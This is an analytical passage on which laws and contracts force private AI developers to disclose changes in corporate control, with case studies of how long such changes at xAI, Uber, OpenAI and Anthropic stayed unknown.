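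The SEC is unlikely to make private AI developers disclose control moves unless Congress requires it. In *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Revitalizing Public Markets*, SEC chair Paul Atkins (2026) defended a proposal to repeal the agency's climate disclosure rules, arguing that they went beyond its legal authority and had lost their link to what matters to investors. Control of a company matters to its investors, so a rule about control would be easier to defend. But if a private developer's investors already know who is in charge, the SEC would have to justify public disclosure by the interests of people who aren't investors, the kind of purpose Atkins rejects. Congress could create the duty itself and base it on what a developer's models can do, regardless of how many shareholders the developer has.

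## What private AI developers must still reveal, and to whom

The third premise, that private AI developers have no duty equivalent to a public company's, is true of SEC event reports. But state law, federal law, contracts and two new AI statutes still require private developers to disclose some control moves to some people.

The public, shareholders, regulators and business partners can do different things with news of a control move. A shareholder can ask a court to undo an invalid election, an attorney general can sue on the public's behalf, and a supplier may be able to end a contract. Most members of the public can only complain, but the public also includes journalists and legislators, who can do more.

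### Charters and other state records

Most large US startups, including OpenAI, incorporate in Delaware. A Delaware company must file every charter amendment with the state before the amendment can take effect. Anyone can buy a copy for a small fee without giving a reason, so a company that creates shares with extra votes leaves a public record.

The state doesn't announce these filings, however, so they are useful only if someone thinks to request them. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety commitments, obtained Anthropic's charters from Delaware while the company was private and shared them online. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, used the copies to compare the company's stated purpose in 2021 with later versions.

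In the invented example of the four directors, on day 34 the coalition issues itself shares that carry most of the votes. At a Delaware company, the document creating those shares would be on file by then. A suspicious investor who ordered the charter on day 35 would learn of the plan 35 days before the newspaper did, but could no longer stop it, because the shares would have been issued the day before.

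Many other documents about control are never filed with the state. Bylaws, shareholders' voting agreements, and board resolutions to appoint or dismiss a chief executive all stay private.

Delaware collects directors' names in an annual report due by March 1 and sells copies to anyone who asks. But the report shows only who is on the board when the company files it. If a coalition fills three new seats on March 2, the next report may be almost a year away. A Delaware company with offices in California must also give that state the names of its chief executive, secretary and chief financial officer in an annual statement. The statement is free online, but it doesn't list the directors of out-of-state companies.

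### What shareholders can find out

When a Delaware company calls a special shareholders' meeting, the notice must state the purpose. But when a majority acts by written consent, as National Amusements did at CBS, Section 228 of the Delaware Code requires only "prompt notice" afterward to the shareholders who didn't sign. The statute doesn't define "prompt" as a number of days.

Suppose holders of 55% of the votes want to replace two directors of a private developer. If they call a meeting, the other shareholders have at least 10 days beforehand to object or go to court. If they act by written consent, the others may learn of the change only after it has taken effect. The majority can sign a consent up to 60 days before it takes effect, although any of them can withdraw until then. The SEC's 20-day wait for some written consents doesn't apply, because it covers only companies with registered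 shares.

The notice duty in Section 228 covers decisions by shareholders, not directors. In the four-director example, the board creates the new seats and issues the shares, so it wouldn't entitle investors to notice. Delaware law normally lets the directors in office fill new seats themselves.

The rules on voting agreements also leave a gap. Shareholders who transfer their shares to a voting trust, which votes on their behalf, must deposit the trust agreement at one of the company's offices, where any other shareholder can read it. If they instead keep their shares and sign an agreement to vote together, Section 218 of the Code allows the agreement but doesn't require them to deposit it anywhere, so founders who want to hide a pact would choose this option.

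A shareholder who suspects something can ask to inspect the company's records under Section 220, which Delaware narrowed in 2025. The shareholder must act in good faith, describe the purpose and the records "with reasonable particularity", and ask only for records specifically related to that purpose. The records available include:

- the charter and bylaws
- board minutes and the materials directors received
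- consents that shareholders signed in the past three years
- contracts in which the company gives a shareholder a say over its decisions

The last kind of contract can shift control without changing the charter, for example by requiring the board to get a founder's approval before replacing the chief executive.

Shareholders normally can't get a company's emails and text messages. A court can order the company to produce them only if the shareholder shows a compelling need and proves by clear and convincing evidence that they are necessary. This restriction matters because a coalition's first agreement is more likely to be in a text message than in the minutes. The exception is a company that hasn't kept minutes or certain other basic records, which the court can order to hand over the nearest equivalent.

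If the company refuses or doesn't reply within five business days, the shareholder can sue. These cases are meant to be quick but can take months. Even if the shareholder wins, the company can impose reasonable confidentiality restrictions, so the public may learn nothing. Some startups also make employees waive their inspection rights when they accept stock.

Directors have a broader right than investors to examine records for purposes related to their position, so an outvoted director could learn the details of a control move much faster. Directors and shareholders can also ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to decide whether someone validly holds office. Such a lawsuit will often be the first public sign of a boardroom dispute.

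### Federal filings and a register that US companies can ignore

A private company that sells shares under Regulation D must file a short notice, Form D, within 15 days of the first sale. The SEC publishes it on EDGAR. The form lists the size of the offering, the amount sold, the number of investors and the names of the directors and executive officers. It omits the investors' names and the number of votes they received. When xAI was still private, its Form D of December 2024 showed that it had raised about $6 billion from 97 unnamed investors.

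Form D can reveal a new director if the company is raising money. During an offering, the company should amend the form when someone joins the board, but it doesn't have to do so just because a person it has already named changes jobs. The duty to update ends when the offering does. Some startups avoid the form by relying on the Securities Act's general exemption for private sales instead of Regulation D.

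Antitrust law requires earlier notice, but to fewer people. A buyer who would end up with more than roughly $130 million of a company's voting shares must usually notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, then wait 30 days before completing the purchase. At a company worth $1.25 trillion, $130 million is about 0.01% of the shares. Passive investors can buy up to 10% without filing, but that exemption isn't meant for executives or directors.

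The agencies must keep the notices confidential, though they publish the parties' names if they end the waiting period early. The rule also applies only when someone acquires shares, so five founders who already own theirs can agree to vote together without notifying anyone.

The ban on securities fraud lets people who buy a private developer's shares sue if the company lies to them about voting agreements, but the company can usually stay silent about them. Large investors can solve this by insisting on a written list of directors, shareholders and voting agreements before they pay.

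The United States briefly had a federal ownership register. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required many companies to tell the Treasury who owned at least 25% of them or exercised substantial control over them, and to report changes within 30 days. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States from reporting.

That decision made little difference to the largest developers, because the Act had always exempted companies with more than 20 full-time US employees, a US office and over $5 million in US revenue. The Act might have been most useful for identifying who was behind small companies set up to hold founders' votes, but only the government and, in some cases, banks could have seen that information.

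### The British register of controlling persons

Since 2016, Britain has required private companies to identify the people who control them, and anyone can search the register online for free. The register covers people who hold more than 25% of the shares or votes, can appoint or remove most of the board, or otherwise have significant influence or control. A company generally has 14 days to report a change once it has confirmed the details, and it must also report new and departing directors within 14 days.

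The register also covers agreements to vote together. If two founders with 15% of the votes each formally agree to vote as one, British law treats each of them as holding 30%, and the company has to list both. At a private Delaware company, the same agreement could stay undisclosed.

Still, a British coalition could evade the register for a while. Two founders with 12% each would stay below the threshold, and the company can report only the agreements it knows about. The register also lists stakes in broad bands, so it wouldn't reveal that a founder had gone from 30% to 49% of the votes. But it shows that a country can make private companies disclose who controls them without making them publish quarterly accounts.

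### OpenAI's promises to two attorneys general

Because a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI, the company has duties that other private developers lack. State attorneys general supervise charities. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries under Delaware law, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity".

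In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to object after OpenAI made several promises. OpenAI's foundation kept Class N shares, which give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors.

The most precise promise is in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of the following:

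- a change of control of the company
- a change to the company's mission
- a charter amendment that ends the foundation's sole right to appoint directors or otherwise materially reduces its Class N rights
- a move of either headquarters out of California

The notice must include all material facts, or it doesn't count. The attorney general can hire experts to review the plan at the foundation's expense.

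Suppose the foundation decides to let investors share its right to appoint directors, and its notice arrives at 6 p.m. on Friday, March 5, 2027. Because the notice arrived after 5 p.m., it counts as filed on Monday, March 8, and the foundation can't consent before March 29. This gives the attorney general three weeks to respond before the legal act (L). But the memorandum doesn't require either side to publish the notice, so the public might not hear of the plan until after March 29.

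The memorandum doesn't give the attorney general a veto over these changes. If the foundation goes ahead despite objections, the state would have to sue under either the agreement or its general powers over charities.

Many of the most likely control moves aren't on the list. The foundation doesn't have to give California 21 days' notice before it appoints or removes one of the company's directors, before the company dismisses its chief executive, or before the foundation's own board changes, although that board ultimately controls everything else. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's original restructuring plan, points out that the foundation's right to fire the company's directors is not exclusive. The memorandum is consistent with this, since it describes the power to appoint directors as "sole" but not the power to fire them.

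OpenAI also promised California advance notice of any material change to the authority of the foundation's safety committee, which can halt the release of a model. The memorandum doesn't specify how far in advance. Delaware secured a broader promise of "advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance", which could well cover replacing half the board. But the Delaware Department of Justice's announcement doesn't define "significant" or specify a number of days.

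Some of the promises restrict control moves directly. The company needs the foundation's written approval to create most new shares that carry a vote on directors, so a coalition on the company's board couldn't copy the four-director scheme on its own. But the two boards can overlap heavily, because the promises require only two of the foundation's directors, including the chair of the safety committee, to stay off the company's board. If the foundation's other directors all serve on both boards, the same people may request and grant approval.

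Regular meetings with the California attorney general's staff could fill some of the gaps. OpenAI's senior managers must be available to meet them every quarter, and members of a foundation committee twice a year. OpenAI must also give the office timely information about its operations before these meetings. A state lawyer could ask at each meeting whether anybody has joined or left either board. The company must also publish a report on progress toward its mission at least once a year, but the report needn't cover who is in charge.

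The foundation's tax return is a slower source. US charities file Form 990 every year and must show it to anyone who asks. It lists everyone who served on the board during the year and describes significant changes to the charity's governing documents. A director who joined the foundation in January 2026 would first appear in the return for 2026, which is due on May 17, 2027, or November 15 with an extension. That could be 22 months after the appointment. Most other private developers don't file Form 990, because a public benefit corporation isn't a charity.

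### Investors and business partners

Public companies that own large stakes in private developers sometimes have to disclose information about them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that OpenAI's restructuring left Microsoft with a stake of roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion, and the foundation with a slightly smaller one. Microsoft's report for the quarter ending in September 2025 showed that OpenAI had reduced Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion. Journalists calculated from this that OpenAI had lost more than $11 billion that quarter.

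But investors report what matters to their own shareholders. Microsoft has to account for OpenAI's losses because they reduce its profits, but a new majority on OpenAI's board may not affect Microsoft's results for years. Microsoft would have a stronger reason to report the change if it threatened an important contract between the two companies. Even then, Microsoft would normally describe how the change affected its own business, not how OpenAI's directors had voted.

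Investors who put large sums into a startup often negotiate for regular financial reports, a seat on the board or a veto over charter amendments. These rights can give them warning of a control move, but they must usually keep it confidential.

Lenders, cloud suppliers and large customers may have change-of-control clauses in their contracts with a private AI developer. A typical clause lets them end the contract or demand repayment if someone new acquires most of the developer's votes or assets. It is much less likely to apply when a board dismisses its chief executive or founders agree to vote together. A US government contractor with clearance to handle classified work at its facilities must report changes in its key managers as well as its ownership, but the government doesn't publish those reports.

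### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have trained or begun training a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A laboratory with billions of dollars in funding but little revenue is therefore exempt from most of the law, as Safe Superintelligence probably is.

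AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) contains no duty to disclose owners, directors, voting rights or a change of control. The closest requirement is that large developers publish a safety framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including their "internal governance practices" for carrying out the framework. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

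A developer's framework can expose some control moves. If it requires a safety committee to approve every release, and a coalition wants to abolish the committee, the company has to rewrite the framework and explain why. If the company keeps the old text but ignores the committee, it violates the law and risks a penalty of up to $1 million. But if the framework requires only that "senior leadership" approve releases, the coalition can replace all the senior leaders without changing the framework.

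SB 53 also requires a large developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of models. The developer must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. In principle, these summaries could help in the earlier example, where an executive and four engineers become the only people with unsupervised access to the strongest model.

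In practice, the law's definition of catastrophic risk gets in the way. It covers an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, but only if the model:

- gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight
- escapes the control of its developer or user

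A model that faithfully helps five people take over a company does none of these things. Humans do oversee it, but they are the people carrying out the takeover. The developer could mention in its summary that only a few people have access to the model, but SB 53 doesn't require it to disclose who can use the model.

The developer must also explain in the framework how it protects unreleased models from insiders who might alter or copy them without permission. That explanation wouldn't necessarily reveal the five either, since they only use the model and may have permission to do so.

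The public can't request the summaries, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. The state's annual report on safety incidents will be anonymized, and it won't cover boardroom coups, only incidents such as deaths after a developer loses control of a model, or a model deceiving its developer in a dangerous way. SB 53 separately protects some employees who report dangers.

### New York's RAISE Act

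New York goes further and will require private developers to say who owns them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Registration is already open, and on November 17 the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

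Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a private developer must give the state a list of everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, or has done so in the past five years. A publicly traded developer has to name only owners of 50% or more, presumably because the SEC already publishes the smaller stakes. Developers file these disclosures with the new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT).

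A developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if a model changes hands or the information in the statement changes materially. A new 5% owner would probably count as a material change. But the law doesn't set a number of days for that renewal, whereas an investor who might seek control of a listed company has five business days to disclose their stake.

OpenAI's first list should include the foundation and Microsoft, unless later share sales have reduced their stakes far more than seems likely. The state may learn little from it about a possible insider coalition, because an executive could hold $50 billion of OpenAI's stock and still be below 5%. The law also doesn't say whether a 5% "interest" includes votes. If votes don't count, a founder with 2% of the shares but most of the votes could be missing from the list.

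The required contents don't include directors, officers or voting agreements either. A board could dismiss the chief executive and double its own size without making anything in the statement out of date. However, the law lets DIGIT require developers to provide other information, so the office could ask for the names of directors and the number of votes each owner controls without new legislation.

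It is also unclear whether the public will see the lists of owners. DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without staff contact details, but the law doesn't specify whether that list will include owners. A separate provision of the Act, on the New York State Senate's website, exempts incident reports and assessments of internal use from public records requests, but it doesn't mention ownership statements. A journalist could therefore request one, and the developer would probably object that it contains trade secrets.

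The penalty for filing late or failing to correct false information is $1,000 a day. At that rate, OpenAI could hide an owner for more than four years before its penalties reached the amount Musk's trust paid over the trust's Twitter stake.

The rest of the RAISE Act resembles SB 53. Large developers must report critical safety incidents to DIGIT within 72 hours and file catastrophic risk assessments every quarter, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026). New York is stricter about the safety framework. Under the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, while California requires only a description of the developer's approach. If DIGIT insists on that detail, developers may find it harder to be vague about who approves a release.

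### The duties side by side

| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Audience | What it shows about control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delaware charter filing | A charter amendment or new class of shares | Before it takes effect | Anyone who asks | Votes per share, but not who holds them |
| Delaware annual report | Start of the year | March 1 | Anyone who asks | Directors on the filing date |
| Notice of written consent | A shareholder decision that some holders didn't sign | "Prompt" | Shareholders who didn't sign | What the majority decided |
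| Inspection of records | A shareholder's demand | Five business days, then a lawsuit | That shareholder | Board minutes, consents and some contracts |
| Form D | First sale under Regulation D | 15 days | Public | Directors and executive officers |
| Merger notice | A purchase that takes a holder above roughly $130 million of voting shares | 30 days before completion | Antitrust agencies | The buyer and the stake |
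| Ban on fraud | A share sale | None | Buyers of the shares | Nothing, unless the company chooses to speak or has to correct a half-truth |
| Federal ownership register | None for US companies since March 2025 | None | None | Nothing |
| OpenAI's promise to California | A change of control, mission or the foundation's Class N rights | 21 days before consent | California's attorney general | The plan and all material facts |
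| OpenAI's promise on its safety committee | A material change to the committee's authority | In advance | California's attorney general | Who can halt a release |
| OpenAI's promise to Delaware | A significant governance change | In advance | Delaware's attorney general | The planned change |
| OpenAI Foundation's tax return | End of the tax year | About 4½ months, or 10½ with an extension | Public | The foundation's directors and changes to its governing documents |
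| Public investors' reports | End of the quarter, or an event that matters to the investor | Depends on the investor's own duties | Public | The investor's stake, and sometimes its rights |
| Contract clauses | Usually a sale of most votes or assets | Set by the contract | Business partners | The new controller |
| SB 53 safety framework | A material change to the framework | 30 days | Public | Only the governance that the framework describes |
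| SB 53 internal-use summary | Passage of time | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | California's Office of Emergency Services | Catastrophic risks, but not necessarily who has access |
| RAISE Act ownership statement | Registration, a material change or two years | January 1, 2027 for the first; no set number of days after a change | DIGIT, and possibly the public | Owners of 5% or more |

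The third premise is therefore too strong, since private developers must disclose some control moves. But none of these duties requires a developer to tell the public promptly that its board or chief executive has changed, as Form 8-K requires of public companies. Shareholders and regulators sometimes get better information, in a few cases before the move takes effect.

OpenAI's promises only partly reduce the effect of its private status. Its memorandum with California has no end date, and neither side can terminate it alone, so the 21-day notice should still apply after OpenAI lists its shares. The attorney general would therefore learn of a planned change of control at the same time whether OpenAI was private or listed, but everyone else would learn of it sooner if it was listed.

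## How long control changes at private companies stayed unknown

The fourth premise, that nothing else reveals control moves as fast as forced disclosure, depends on how quickly news gets out of private companies. Some past control changes at Uber and three AI developers became public the same day, while others took more than a year.

Outsiders rarely know when the people behind a change first agreed on it (A), so the delays here run from the legal act (L) to public knowledge (K). The full concealment period is always longer. Two of the examples, xAI's legal status and OpenAI's venture fund, didn't change who could direct the company, so they aren't strictly control moves. They still matter here because the first concerns what directors must consider and the second concerns what a chief executive personally controls.

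### xAI's public benefit status

xAI's formation date is March 9, 2023, according to SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a page from Nevada's online business register. As Peterson, in *Musk’s xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With ‘Positive Impact’ Goal*, reported, it was a benefit corporation, whose directors must consider its effect on society as well as its shareholders' interests. Nevada law also required a yearly outside assessment of whether xAI was keeping that commitment and a published report on its public impact, according to The Decoder.

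xAI gave up this status in May 2024 without announcing it. Musk was fighting OpenAI in court at the time, accusing it of abandoning its own public mission. CNBC revealed the change in August 2025, about 15 months later, and MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* traced the story to records filed with Nevada's secretary of state. On May 5, 2025, Fortune (2025) was still listing xAI among the AI companies that had chosen to be public benefit corporations.

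A public company would have had to disclose the change at least 13 months sooner. If it had asked shareholders to approve the new charter, it would have filed a proxy statement before the vote. Even without a proxy statement, it would have had to file a Form 8-K by June 6, 2024, for a change made on the last day of May.

Earlier publicity would have embarrassed Musk in the dispute with OpenAI, but it probably wouldn't have saved the company's benefit status, because Musk dominated the company and the public had no vote. If outsiders couldn't have reversed the change once it took effect, a report four days later would have shortened the concealment by more than a year without giving them any chance to stop the change.

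Investors were better placed than the public to learn that xAI had given up its benefit status. xAI raised about $6 billion in December 2024, seven months after the change, and anyone considering a large investment could have read the charter first and refused to invest if the benefit status mattered to them. The public had a weaker clue in the absence of a yearly report, which a company no longer has to publish once it gives up that status. But outsiders could not tell from a missing report whether it was late or had been discontinued.

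### Three board seats at Uber

In June 2016 Uber's shareholders enlarged the board from eight voting directors to eleven and gave Travis Kalanick, then chief executive, the sole right to fill the new seats. The arrangement became widely known 13 or 14 months later, on August 10, 2017, when the venture capital firm Benchmark sued Kalanick in Delaware. Bloomberg's *A Major Uber Investor Just Sued to Remove Travis Kalanick* (2017) reported the case that afternoon. People who followed Uber closely may have heard about the seats earlier.

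Benchmark had known about them from the start. It owned about 13% of Uber, had a director on the board and had approved the change. In its complaint, which Courthouse News quoted, Benchmark alleged that Kalanick had concealed "gross mismanagement and other misconduct" and that it would never have approved the new charter and voting agreement if it had known of this. Kalanick's spokesperson called the lawsuit "completely without merit".

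Benchmark would therefore have learned nothing new from a notice about the three seats. The rules for proxy statements might have helped more, because they require a company to give its reasons for a charter amendment and forbid it to mislead shareholders. But a chief executive who is hiding misconduct may well keep it out of the proxy statement too.

A year after the vote, on June 20, 2017, Kalanick resigned as chief executive and lost the board seat that came with the job. He immediately appointed himself to one of the three new seats, according to eWeek's *VC Firm Benchmark Capital Sues to Oust Kalanick From Uber's Board*. This kept him on the board that was choosing his successor.

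According to Axios' *Scoop*, Benchmark said it did not sue for fraud at the time because Kalanick had promised in writing to give the other two seats to independent directors approved by the whole board. It sued after Kalanick, by its account, refused to put the promise into a revised voting agreement. How soon the public learned of the seats therefore depended partly on how long Benchmark was willing to negotiate in private.

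Outsiders might have learned about the seats much later if Benchmark had gone straight to arbitration. Fortune (2017) reported that Kalanick argued the dispute belonged in arbitration and that many shareholders criticized Benchmark for suing. The judge sent the case to arbitration at the end of August, but the complaint was already public by then.

At a public Delaware company, a shareholder vote on the new seats would have required a preliminary proxy statement about 20 days in advance. The public would then have known about the seats at least 14 months before the lawsuit. But Uber's main investors supported Kalanick in 2016, so a warning to everyone else would probably not have changed the vote.

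Even after the seats became public in 2017, Kalanick filled the two vacancies without consulting the board. He did so in late September, seven weeks after the lawsuit, and the directors responded by agreeing to the reforms that ended his special voting rights. The public learned of the seats before the point of no return (N), but the investors and directors who acted had known about them for over a year.

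### Who owned OpenAI's venture fund

OpenAI launched its Startup Fund in late 2021 to invest in young AI companies. Altman described it as a "corporate venture fund", which suggests that OpenAI owned it. On February 15, 2024, a little over two years after the launch, Axios' *Sam Altman owns OpenAI's venture capital fund* reported from federal securities filings that Altman owned the fund.

OpenAI's Startup Fund had $175 million in commitments by May 2023, and its investors included Microsoft. Sam Altman raised the money and made the investment decisions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI removes Sam Altman's ownership of its Startup Fund* (2024). Filings listed Altman as holding a stake of more than 75%, but a spokesperson told Fortune (2024) that he wouldn't benefit financially. OpenAI said it put the fund in Altman's name because this was the quickest way to start, and that it always meant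 the arrangement to be temporary.

Both accounts can be true, because one person can have the legal power to run a fund while others receive the profits. Owning the fund gave Altman, the chief executive, personal authority over money that outsiders had invested under OpenAI's name, though it gave him no votes on OpenAI's board. A director would want to know about that authority when judging how independent he was of the company's business partners. Helen Toner, a former director, said in May 2024 that Altman hadn't told the board he owned the fund. If the directors had known in 2022, they could have asked for a transfer then.

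A listed company might not have disclosed the arrangement any sooner. No item of Form 8-K clearly covers it. The annual proxy statement must describe large dealings between a company and its top officers, and OpenAI's first one after the fund's launch would have come out in 2022. But the rule applies only if the officer has a material interest in the dealings, so a company that believed its chief executive had no financial interest might have left the fund out.

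OpenAI then changed the arrangement, and a filing of March 29, 2024, showed that Altman no longer owned or controlled the fund. Reporters had a reason to look by then, and Reuters had the news by April 2, four days after the filing. The first set of facts had taken more than two years to reach the public, although it also appeared in filings with the same agency.

### Altman's dismissal in November 2023

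On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and announced it the same day. Mira Murati, the technology chief they made interim chief executive, had learned of the decision the night before. Microsoft, the largest investor, heard only shortly before the public did.

A listed company would have had until Friday, November 24, to file its Form 8-K, because Thursday was Thanksgiving. OpenAI had already agreed to take Altman back by then. The day on which disclosure would have been required (F) was a week later than the day the news actually came out (R), so private status gave the directors no extra time.

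The four OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman concealed their plan until they acted. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four, testified in 2025 that he had considered proposing the dismissal for at least a year, though the four probably agreed on it much later. A list of press coverage kept by the writer Gwern includes a 2024 New York Times report that Mira Murati had brought questions about Altman's management to the board before the dismissal. The public learned of those conversations months after they took place.

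After OpenAI announced Altman's dismissal, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and within five days the company agreed to reinstate him. If staff and investors had known two weeks earlier, they could have applied the same pressure before the directors voted, which would very likely have changed the result. The directors' concealment mattered more here than in any of the cases with long delays, but public status wouldn't have prevented it, because directors of a listed company can also plan a dismissal in secret.

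The announcement gave only a vague reason, that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board. A listed company could have been equally vague in a Form 8-K. Gwern's list also includes a 2024 report that the SEC was investigating whether OpenAI's investors had been misled. The SEC could investigate because the ban on securities fraud also covers private companies.

### Anthropic's move from private to public

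Anthropic changed its voting structure while preparing to list, so its case shows what outsiders could learn about a private company before disclosure became mandatory. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement and had not yet set the price or number of shares.

The Information, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported on August 18 that Anthropic was preparing to give its founders shares with extra votes. Reuters' *Anthropic prepares supervoting power for founders ahead of IPO, The Information reports* (2026) repeated the news the same day. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owned only about 2% of the company, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*, so ordinary shares alone would have given him little influence over a shareholder vote. The exact terms were still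 unknown, and the plan could have changed.

Outsiders learned about this plan from the leak in August, at a stage when even a public company would not have had to report it.

Lichtenberg reported that Anthropic's trust had its shares consolidated on September 17, with one new share replacing every 1,000 old ones. A listed company that amended its charter to do this would have had until September 23 to file a Form 8-K. Lichtenberg's article appeared 39 days after the consolidation, on October 26. The delay made almost no difference to control, because the trust kept the same right to elect directors with one share as with 1,000.

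The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that by September 24 the company was asking shareholders to vote for the plan for the founders. The founders would together hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, as long as three of the seven kept a minimum number of shares, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026). Employees would get a separate class of shares to break ties on some questions.

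A listed company would have had to publish a preliminary proxy statement before sending the proposal to shareholders, but Anthropic could send it to its investors privately. Since the news leaked while the vote was still under way, the public probably learned of the proposal days or weeks later than it would have under the proxy rules.

On September 28, Reuters described the founders' company, Founder LLC, from a copy of the draft prospectus, in a report reprinted by Ya Libnan. Anthropic published the prospectus with the full terms on October 26, 69 days after the first leak. Anyone could then check the earlier reports against it and find details they had omitted.

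The founders' voting control had not yet taken effect. Anthropic planned to issue the decisive share immediately before completing the offering, which it did in November. The public therefore knew of the change (K) about three months before the legal act (L), making this the only change in the group with a negative delay.

The main term didn't change during three months of publicity, and the founders received the 50.1% that The Information had reported in September. Existing shareholders could have rejected the proposal, and new investors could have refused to buy. In late October, investors expected a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion, down from a projection of $2 trillion in August, according to The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026). The voting terms may have contributed to the drop, but so may many other things, including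 the market's overall view of AI companies.

If Anthropic had made these changes without planning to go public, outsiders would have learned less about them. The new class of shares would have appeared in the charter filed with Delaware, but the founders' agreement on how to vote those shares might have stayed private indefinitely.

### Public records that nobody checked

The longest delays had little to do with legal secrecy. Nevada's records showed xAI's change of status, and federal filings listed Altman as the owner of the Startup Fund. Uber had to file its amended charter with Delaware in 2016, although the provision that let Kalanick choose the directors may have been only in the private voting agreement.

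In these cases, how long a change stayed unknown depended mainly on when someone thought to look. Someone printed xAI's filing history from Nevada's website by April 14, 2023, only 36 days after the company was formed, when reporters were curious about Musk's new venture. A person who checked the same website once a month would probably have noticed the change of status by the end of June 2024, cutting the delay from 15 months to weeks without any new disclosure law.

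This is some evidence against the fourth premise, since the information was available almost as early as a Form 8-K would have been. But investors, journalists and automated services watch a large company's event reports, and the numbered items make the type of event obvious. An amendment in a state register doesn't get that attention. Forced disclosure therefore both makes the information available and puts it where people are already looking.

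Publishing information in a federal filing doesn't guarantee that people will notice it. Federal securities filings disclosed Altman's ownership of the fund, but the fund was a private investment vehicle and few people had reason to read them. A control move that a company reported only in an obscure filing could also go unnoticed.

Someone watching the registers would also miss moves that leave no public document. An earlier Anthropic charter tied one step in the trust's growing power over the board to the date when the directors determined that the company had raised $6 billion. Anyone who requested the charter could read this condition, but the directors didn't have to file their determination with the state, so control could shift without outsiders having a reliable way to know the date.

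### Why these cases can't give an average

The sample includes only changes that eventually became public, and those still undiscovered may have the longest delays. It is also very small and consists of famous companies that reporters follow closely. A small, little-known laboratory could probably keep a similar change quiet for longer.

The bias runs in both directions. A hidden change makes a better story than one announced promptly, so people looking for examples tend to find the ones disclosed late. As an invented example, suppose control changed at ten private companies in January 2024. Four announced it the same day, reporters discovered three others after 12 months, and the remaining three were still secret in December 2026.

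- The three changes that reporters discovered have an average delay of 12 months.
- The seven known changes have an average of about five months, because four of them had no delay.
- All ten have an average of at least 14 months, because the three secret ones have already lasted 35 months each.

The last figure grows every month the secrets are kept, and no one could calculate it from the published stories alone.

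If a company changed its voting rights in June 2026 and the news takes 14 months to come out, a list made in December 2026 can't include that change, but it can include one from the same month that came out in two days. Any comparison of recent years with earlier ones will therefore make private companies look more open than they are.

Lichtenberg cites several large samples from Jay Ritter on related questions. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years after listing, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. These figures don't measure secrecy, and they cover companies only from the time they list.

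A better test would start from the records instead of the news. A researcher could collect every charter amendment that a few hundred private companies filed in a given year, pick out those that changed voting rights or board seats, and search for the first public mention of each. Doing the same for public companies of similar size would give an estimate of R − F that included changes no reporter noticed. It would still miss secret agreements to vote together, because the parties don't have to file them.

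Anthropic's 2021 charter committed it to developing AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and later versions changed this to the "long term benefit of humanity". Willison described the change in February 2026, using copies of the charter from Delaware. The new wording didn't transfer any votes, but a clause that did could have been in the same files.

### The delays compared

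A negative delay means that the public learned of the change before it took legal effect.

| Change | Legal act | Public learned | Channel | Disclosure by a public company | Delay | Could earlier knowledge have changed the result? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| xAI gives up benefit status | May 2024 | August 2025 | Nevada records, through CNBC | Before a shareholder vote, or within four business days of the change | About 15 months | Probably not |
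| Kalanick gains the right to fill three Uber seats | June 2016 | August 10, 2017 | Benchmark's lawsuit | About 20 days before the shareholder vote | 13 or 14 months | Probably not, since the main investors already knew |
| Altman owns the OpenAI Startup Fund | Late 2021 | February 15, 2024 | Federal filings, through Axios | Perhaps the 2022 proxy statement | Just over two years | Possibly, if the board had known |
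| Altman gives up the fund | By March 29, 2024 | By April 2, 2024 | Federal filing, through the press | Probably none | Four days from the filing | There was little reason to oppose it |
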